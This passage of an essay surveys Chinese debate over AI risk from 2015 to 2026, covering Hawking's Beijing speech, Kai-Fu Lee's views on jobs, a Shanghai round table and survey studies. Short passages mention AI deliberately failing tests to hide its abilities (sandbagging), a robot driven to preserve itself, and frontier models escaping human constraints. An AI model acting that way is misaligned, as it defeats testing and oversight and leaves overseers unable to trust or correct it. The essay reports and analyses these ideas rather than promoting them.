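Hawking apologised in case he had frightened his listeners, and told them they could influence what researchers did next. He also said he was "at heart an optimist" and that the end of disease and poverty was conceivable. Several paragraphs of his speech to the conference repeated, almost word for word, the January 2015 letter that LeCun had signed.

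The Chinese translation made Hawking sound more drastic. In English, he suggested that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and focus research not only on making AI more capable but also on making it benefit society. The Chinese version turned this call for reflection into a suggestion that research itself should perhaps pause, and it dropped "not only", so that the focus would shift from capability to social benefit. Elsewhere the translator seems to have worked from a bad transcript. Hawking evidently asked whether such "dystopic" outcomes were possible, but the published English has "days topic", and the Chinese version has him asking whether "such topics nowadays" will become reality.

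State media emphasized different parts of the event. In China Daily, Ma (2017) opened *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI* with HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hawking had also mentioned HAL, but only to add that it was fiction. Ma wrote that other participants echoed Hawking's views, and included the potential benefits of AI but left out Hawking's optimism. *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017), from the state broadcaster's English channel, CGTN, reported that not everyone agreed and gave Kai-Fu Lee as an example.

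### Eight questions and Kai-Fu Lee's reply

Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China, now headed the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. His question was the first of the eight the host put to Hawking and the only one about restraint, though Lee wanted to restrain companies. He said the big internet firms held huge amounts of data and could not resist profiting from it at the expense of users' privacy, which also made it harder for small firms to innovate. Hawking answered that, as he understood it, the companies used the data only for statistics, but that any use of personal information should be banned. He added that quantum encryption would help, although the security services would object. He did not address Lee's point about small firms.

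The other questioners mostly wanted to hear from a famous physicist:

- Fu Sheng, who ran the app company Cheetah Mobile, asked whether the soul might be a quantum phenomenon. Hawking called the afterlife a fairy story, and said that computers' victories at chess and Go showed that brains and computers do not differ in essence.
- Zhang Yaqin, Baidu's president, asked what would follow data-driven computing as a way of understanding the world. Hawking wanted a quantum theory that includes gravity.
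- The Stanford physicist Zhang Shoucheng asked which human achievements to describe to aliens on the back of an envelope. Hawking chose Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's last theorem.
- The host asked for three books that technology leaders should read. Hawking said that they should be writing books instead.
- A user of Weibo asked what people should always do and never do. They should try to understand as much as they can, Hawking replied, and never give up.
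- Another Weibo user asked what would drive the next revolution. Hawking named AI and quantum computing, and added that people must control AI and not the other way round.
- Hu Haiquan, a musician and investor, asked which disasters of humanity's own making might wipe it out before it could settle other planets. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water.

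His answer to Fu went too far, because a program that beats people at one game is weak evidence about brains in general, as Wei Hui and others had pointed out. The list he gave Hu is surprising because it does not include AI.

Lee responded from the stage after the speech. In the transcript published by Sinovation Ventures (创新工场), he called the future Hawking had described real. He said it was unknown whether AI would become conscious, improve itself or control people, but useful applications were certain. CGTN reported a firmer answer, that AI might one day destroy humanity but that this was still far off with current technology. Lee preferred to discuss the wealth AI would create, misconduct by companies with the best AI and data, people whose jobs would disappear within 10 to 15 years, and what AI developers should do with their talents. By June, in a New York Times article, he put machine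 control of humans hundreds of years away, Huanqiu (环球网, 2017) reported.

"Hundreds of years away" is a stronger claim than "unknown", and it needs evidence about the speed of progress that neither account contains. Lee also had money at stake, since his firm invested in AI companies. He was right that the abuse of data and the loss of jobs needed attention sooner, but he didn't answer Hawking's point about preparation. Research that might take decades has to start well before anyone needs the result.

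### Were they opponents of AI?

In a July 2017 report in Keji Daobao, Zhu Yehua wrote that Musk and Hawking had always stood "firmly" against the development of AI. As evidence, Zhu cited Hawking's 2016 statement in the Guardian that AI would probably spread unemployment to the middle classes. Zhu also cited Musk, who told American state governors on 15 July 2017 that AI was the greatest threat to civilisation and that governments should step in quickly to supervise it.

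Hawking and Musk both opposed autonomous weapons, but they wanted the development of AI as a whole to continue with more safeguards. Musk had helped to found the AI company OpenAI in 2015, and Tesla was working on self-driving cars. Hawking told the Beijing audience that he had opened a research centre in Cambridge the previous October to study the future of intelligence. After his death in March 2018, an article on the news site Huanqiu (2018) still discussed whether his "AI threat theory" had been foresight or alarmism, but noted that he had also supported the technology.

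Most of the people who sounded calm in the 2017 report were Chinese scientists, including Deng Zhidong and Wang Feiyue. The exception was John Cioffi, an American engineer known as the father of DSL, which provides fast internet over telephone lines. He told a conference in China that nobody needed to worry yet about the threat theory or the singularity. Like Hawking, he was an outsider to AI.

### What readers wrote

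The interview that Zhu Shiqi published on ifeng on 9 March 2016 drew 164 comments, ten of which appear in a saved copy of the page. The most popular, apparently with 151 recommendations, was a Beijing reader's version of the joke about pulling the plug. A man from Tianjin objected that the contest was about Go, and that by this logic a hammer would be more thorough. Someone in Nanchang suggested that Lee repeat his unusual opening the next day and then change course, and said that if AlphaGo still won, it must be very intelligent.

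Zhou and Wang did not reassure every reader. Responding to the headline that it was normal for robots to surpass people, a reader in Sichuan asked whether it would also be normal if a robot killed you. One in Shanghai wrote that building rivals for humanity was no blessing. Another, in Hunan, agreed with the scientists but suspected that Google had obtained Lee's planned openings in advance. Two comments from Chongqing welcomed AI, one as a new technological revolution. A reader in Guangxi expected people to keep their advantage by connecting their brains to electronic neurons. Ten comments are too few to show how common any of these opinions was, but they do show that readers were already using most of the experts' arguments within two days of the first game.

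Hawking's popularity is easier to document than agreement with him. He opened a Weibo account on 12 April 2016, four weeks after the Seoul match, and had more than two million followers within 24 hours (Cheng, 2016, *Hawking joins Sina Weibo and is instant hit*). Users forwarded his greeting over 190,000 times within hours, including some who admitted that his theories baffled them. The next day he announced a project to send tiny spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2016). That month he also answered a user's question about the ancient philosopher Zhuangzi, who dreamed that he was a butterfly. By then he had over 3.5 million followers, according to the investment site PEdaily (2016). When he discussed leaving Earth with a pop star in 2017, he had 4.38 million followers but only about 20 posts, according to RADII's *Stephen Hawking and Chinese Pop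 Superstar Karry Wang Discuss Alien Immigration*. Many of these people probably followed him because they were interested in space, not in his views on AI.

### What researchers measured

Studies of larger samples suggest that the threat debate, despite its famous names, was a small part of what Chinese people read about AI. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020) analysed 140,000 articles published between 2015 and 2018 on WeChat and on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. They combined close reading with software that groups words into topics. Articles on the two platforms were very similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. Companies and government bodies dominated both platforms, and most articles presented AI favourably as a source of economic growth, with little criticism.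 On People's Daily Online, the researchers found no prominent topic devoted to social or ethical questions. Article counts don't measure readership, however, and one widely shared warning can reach more people than hundreds of company announcements.

Chinese coverage of AlphaGo itself was also fairly calm. A comparison of news reports on the Seoul match found that the Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present the program as no threat.

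Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, looked specifically for texts about AI ethics or morality. They hand-coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 answers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, published between late 2014 and the end of 2020.

| | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | researchers, 47.1% | general public, 65.3% |
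| Emphasised risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Saw AI as mainly beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Share of all concerns that were about humanity's future or nature | 10.3% | 9.1% |

This gloomier picture is consistent with the larger study, because people who write about ethics are more likely to discuss dangers. Before 2018, Zhihu users often worried that machines would surpass and threaten humanity, and they cited films such as *The Matrix* more readily than research. WeChat authors often cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Some Zhihu users welcomed the prospect of machines surpassing humanity, and one wrote in 2017 of a new civilisation that would replace an inferior old one.

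An online survey in November 2017 came closest to measuring opinion during the debate. It asked 738 people from a commercial panel, spread across 28 provinces and regions, how far they agreed with various statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 3.90 for statements about AI's benefits and 3.22 for those about its risks. The gap is hard to interpret because one of the four "risk" statements was only that AI would change people's standard of living, and an enthusiast could agree with that. Support for rules, including an international treaty and an agreement among scientists to regulate research, was highest, at 4.01. Internet users in a paid panel don't represent the whole country, but these respondents combined hope for AI with a wish to regulate it, much as Hawking did.

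Optimism was still high in 2026, when more than 85% of Chinese respondents in Stanford University's AI Index saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. But an essay in the magazine Asterisk warned that such answers may also reflect a fear of being left behind.

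## Would AI take people's jobs, and should some research be stopped?

People who rejected Hawking's warning could still worry about their jobs, since a machine does not have to be superintelligent to take one. In *中国人工智能的未来之路* ("The road ahead for AI in China"), a March 2017 paper for the China Development Forum, Dominic Barton (2017), who headed the consulting firm McKinsey, wrote that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol had set off anxiety about jobs as well as fears of uncontrollable machines. But he argued that China needed automation because it was quickly losing the advantage of a large working-age population and had to find another source of growth.

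### Lost jobs or changed jobs?

*人工智能会统治世界吗?马克思早就给出了回答* ("Will AI rule the world? Marx answered long ago"), an article from the news site Guancha that Huanqiu (2017) carried in February, said self-driving vehicles would threaten 2.6 million taxi drivers in China and 30 million people in road haulage, about one Chinese person in 45. It also said automated farming would affect more than 200 million rural workers. These figures count everyone in those occupations and do not predict how many would lose their jobs. Guancha expected mass production of driverless lorries within a few years. Almost ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in several Chinese cities, but people still drive most of the country's taxis and lorries.

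The article had a better argument about speed and skill. Steamships took thirty or forty years to replace large sailing ships, and sailors could easily learn to work on them. AI might remove low-skilled jobs much faster, and the new jobs would require a degree. The article jokingly described turning an assembly-line worker into a software engineer as about as hard as passing the old imperial examinations. Its Marxist solution rested on the argument that companies that cut their wage bills also cut their customers' incomes, so only a different social system, with free training and state-funded work in caring for people, could spread the benefits.

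Kai-Fu Lee proposed a similar remedy in his New York Times article of 24 June 2017, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. He called existing AI "only tools, not a competing form of intelligence". Such a tool takes in a lot of data from one field, such as loan repayments, and uses it to make one kind of decision, such as whether to lend. Lee expected these tools to gradually replace bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals and radiologists, and later drivers and builders. He thought earlier technological revolutions had replaced old jobs with new ones, but this one would mostly destroy jobs. He suggested paying people for "service jobs of love", such as taking an old person to the doctor, and giving a basic income to those who trained or volunteered. Taxes on rich companies would cover the cost.

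That would work only in the countries where the AI companies were based. More data makes a better product, a better product brings in more data, and both attract talent, so Lee expected most of the profits to go to the United States and China. Other countries would have to negotiate with one of the two for welfare payments, and in return let that country's companies keep profiting from their people. Lee disclosed that his own firm had invested in an automated lender.

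*The Real Threat of AI*, a post on the American linguistics blog Language Log, compared Lee's article with a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who predicted that automatic machines would cause unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s. The post described Wiener's prediction as premature and Lee's as more plausible, though perhaps too hasty. It also raised the question of why the richest people should become more generous. Lee's plan depends on governments being able to tax those people, and he did not explain how they would do it.

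Lee's article argued that the loss of jobs would lead to a shift in power, but Zhu Yehua, writing in Keji Daobao, presented it as a new kind of threat theory about the world order instead of jobs. Zhu also quoted Lee in Chinese as saying that AI does not entirely follow human will, a sentence that does not appear in Lee's article. The corresponding passage says that AI would transform the world, "not always for the better". The altered quotation made Lee sound closer to Hawking, whose kind of worry Lee had just called not pressing. In his 2018 book, Lee wrote that mass unemployment, not killer robots, had frightened him during Ke Jie's match.

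To counter these fears, Zhu cited two researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wang Feiyue told the People's Daily on 10 July 2017 that "at the present stage" workplaces that actually used AI had not laid off their traditional workers, only changed their roles. People still had to monitor the AI, gather and analyse information, and guide the process. Yi Jianqiang accepted that AI would disrupt employment, but said that work would take new forms rather than disappear.

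Wang had been bolder after the Seoul match. In *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016) ("From AlphaGo to parallel intelligence"), he wrote that the world had entered an age of "new IT", for "intelligent technology", after the ages of industrial and information technology. Zhu reported that Wang expected a huge new industry to create countless kinds of job, and a new class to appear after farmers and workers. He called its members 智员 or 知员 (both *zhiyuan*), roughly "intelligence workers" or "knowledge workers".

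Wang's remark about the present and Lee's forecast could both be true. They disagreed about whether there would be enough new work, and whether people who lost their jobs could do it. Wang gave no numbers for his new class. If one person can supervise machines that do the work of ten people, nine of those ten jobs disappear and only one changes form.

Lee and the Guancha article both predicted that creative or highly skilled work, such as a trial lawyer's, would be the safest. Language models can now do much skilled desk work, including drafting legal documents, so a degree gives less protection than these predictions implied.

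### Jiang's dilemma and the workshop in Hangzhou

On 8 July 2017, two weeks after Lee's article, more than 300 people attended a discussion that Wen Hui Bao held in Shanghai following Wei Hui's lecture on the limits of AI. The newspaper presented it as a debate between two natural scientists and two humanities scholars. Wei and Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University, faced Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist who also led the discussion. Yu, who had worked hard to learn English and taught sociology in it, asked whether fast, accurate machine translation meant the end of foreign languages as a career.

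Jiang thought AI experts contradicted themselves about jobs. They promised that new technology would create new jobs, but also said AI would eventually be able to do more than 90% of all jobs, which could include the new ones.

A little arithmetic shows the force of the question. Suppose that AI takes a share *p* of existing jobs and the same share of any new ones. To find work for everyone displaced, the economy must create this many new jobs for every 100 old ones:

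100 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 90%, 900 new jobs are needed, because people would get only 90 of them. If *p* is 50%, 100 are enough.

Jiang did not say who had given the figure of 90%. Wei had cited a lower figure in his lecture, attributing to Hawking the prediction that machines would replace half of 750 occupations within 20 years. This resembles a well-known estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who studied 702 occupations in 2013 and put 47% of American jobs at high risk. According to Wen Hui Bao, Wei doubted that machines would fully replace secretaries, taxi drivers or tour guides so soon, because he thought people underestimated how complex such work was. But he accepted that more occupations would disappear.

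An optimist can resolve the dilemma by saying that the 90% refers only to today's jobs. That is consistent, but the optimist must then explain why AI would be worse at future jobs. One possible reason is cost, since a machine that can do a job may still be more expensive than a person. Another is that customers may want a human being, as in Lee's service jobs. Wang's supervisory work is a less convincing reason, because software can also monitor software.

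Jiang added that mass unemployment would inevitably make society unstable, and that AI might eventually even destroy humanity. He later explained the instability by saying that people without work might use their unlimited time to build up discontent, but he gave no reason why unrest should lead to extinction.

Si Lu, a personnel manager in the audience, said her company, which made solar panels in Hangzhou, had installed robot arms to monitor products. One workshop had shrunk from more than 300 people to 80, and productivity had risen. The company now expected workers to program, read equipment data and adjust the process. But she said they were less painstaking than workers twenty or thirty years earlier and often missed defects. She had mixed feelings about where this would end.

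Wei replied that machines easily replace simple, repetitive work. Many factories ran short of labour each year when migrant workers went home for the Spring Festival, and those around Wenzhou were eager to automate. He called the job losses the growing pains of industrial change. Jiang asked whether existing institutions and morals could cope if most people no longer worked.

The 80 workers who stayed fit Wang's and Yi's description well, since their work had changed form. But the workshop had lost more than 220 jobs, and nobody at the event said what happened to the people who held them. Wei was right about growing pains if those people moved to factories that were short of workers, but the new skills of the 80 did not help anyone who did not find such work.

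China led the world in using industrial robots. Jiang also suggested that local governments could support robots that improved a product or the way it was made, but should not encourage those whose only purpose was to cut costs. This distinction is hard to apply, because the robot arms in Hangzhou both changed the process and reduced the workforce.

### The tiger cub

In an April 2015 interview with Liu Liyuan, Jiang had called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He said that no theorem proved a creation could not surpass its creator, and that children were often cleverer than their parents. His own evidence came from a board-game program that learned from experts' games online. It usually beat him, but after he found a Ming dynasty line of play that was missing from its database, his share of wins rose from under 20% to 70%. Jiang wondered whether such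 a program could by itself develop a rule of learning from an opponent who kept beating it. He said that would be frightening, but admitted that evidence was hard to find.

In 2015 Jiang mainly warned that people might notice the danger too late. By 2017 he wanted to stop some technologies at the source. He brought up a slide from the lecture about driverless-car accidents for which no court could convict anyone, and asked Wei what he could do about such harms. Wei answered that researchers understood them poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether that wasn't a problem, and Wei agreed that it was.

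Wei's own example supported Jiang's point. A car's camera can confuse a traffic light with other red and green things. Engineers could instead give every junction an internet address where cars look up the state of the lights. This would work perfectly in theory, but anyone who hacked the site could cause a crash. Wei said a designer would still want to try it because nobody had done it before.

Jiang compared this attitude to raising a tiger because the cub is still too small to eat anyone, and suggested that it would be more reasonable to consider the danger before deciding whether to keep the animal. Wei replied that as long as a risk was small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was technically possible.

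Jiang's comparison of AI to a tiger assumes that AI will become dangerous, which most of the computer scientists in the debate denied. But people who are unsure what AI will become also have a reason to prepare safeguards early. The comparison is therefore a better argument for safety research and legal limits than for a ban.

### Would others carry on?

Lin thought a ban would be useless. If China stopped, American and British scientists would still speed up their work, and China would again fall behind and be beaten, as it had been a hundred years before. He said science could always be used for good or harm, and he blamed the harm on the people who used it, not the scientists. He also gave a 50% chance that people would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out people, but he gave no basis for these figures. Jiang asked why anyone should build the machines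 at those odds.

Jiang nevertheless accepted that competition between countries could justify such research. He recalled that Einstein had written to President Roosevelt because Nazi Germany was studying the atomic bomb, and late in life signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang classed AI as controversial research that China now had no choice but to do. He thought that if China developed military AI, it should do so in the spirit of its "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which had produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

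This was a large concession, because the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any powerful technology. Lin's argument is also incomplete, since it shows that a country may lose by stopping alone, but not that it would lose under an agreement that the others kept. Yu and Wei both mentioned the legal limits on cloning as a model, but countries found human cloning easier to give up because it promises little military or economic advantage. They would be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, and inspectors would find software harder to detect than a nuclear test. Winning the race doesn't help with the control problem either, because a system that nobody can control also endangers the country that builds it.

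### A limit at consciousness

Researchers had started by simulating calculation and moved on to reasoning and memory, but Wei suggested they might have to hold back when they reached human consciousness. His examples came from two films, *I, Robot* and *A.I.*, in which conscious machines suffer or have to hide.

It is hard to tell when research would reach Wei's limit, machine consciousness. He told the audience that consciousness was one of science's great unsolved problems and that taking a system apart might never explain it, so researchers could cross the limit without noticing. Imitating the brain, the approach he favoured, seems the most likely way to reach it. The limit would also not stop researchers from building the capable but unconscious machine that Hawking feared.

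Lin held the opposite view. He expected conscious robots to become a very important research direction and every country to invest heavily in it. Later he added that if people gave such a robot the goal of keeping its body alive, it would use all its abilities to survive. He was explaining why building a conscious robot differs from moving a human mind into one, but his point is close to the argument Hawking had taken from Omohundro.

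Jiang suggested that a truly hostile AI might fail the Turing test on purpose to avoid alarming people. He had already said in 2015 that rebellious machines would agree among themselves to do this. Researchers have since seen language models deliberately underperform on some tests and recognise that they are being tested. One system with a reason to hide an ability is enough to make a test misleading, even without an agreement among machines.

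### The State Council's plan

By coincidence, the State Council, China's cabinet, completed its plan for a new generation of AI on the day of the round table. It published the plan on 20 July. Officials had begun preparing it by September 2016, and its text mentions neither AlphaGo nor the threat theory. Lee, however, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" and noted that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat.

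The plan's main purpose was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It described AI as "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), and this competition was Lin's reason for carrying on. The plan also called for "the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", with regulators concentrating on "the impact on employment" in the near term and "the impact on social ethics" in the long term. By 2025, China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms and be able to assess and control AI's safety.

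The plan's view on jobs was closest to Wang and Yi's. The State Council expected AI to take over simple, repetitive and dangerous tasks, and more comfortable, higher-quality jobs to follow. But it also promised retraining for "people who lose their jobs because of AI", a phrase that the English translation leaves out. Yet it encouraged factories with no workers on the production floor and, unlike Jiang, did not ask whether a robot served any purpose besides cutting costs.

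The plan lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems for international research, without explaining the term. It does not mention human extinction. Its last paragraph calls for the media to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society" and for timely guidance of public opinion.

Qing Yuan (2026) went much further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and might even come to threaten humanity's survival. But in June another Party theory journal, Hongqi Wengao, had printed *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI is, the more we need what?"), in which Yang Jianlei still called AI a tool of production and blamed panic about machines replacing people on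 ignorance of the technology. Qing Yuan did not propose a halt either, but wanted firm safety limits with room for industry to experiment inside them.
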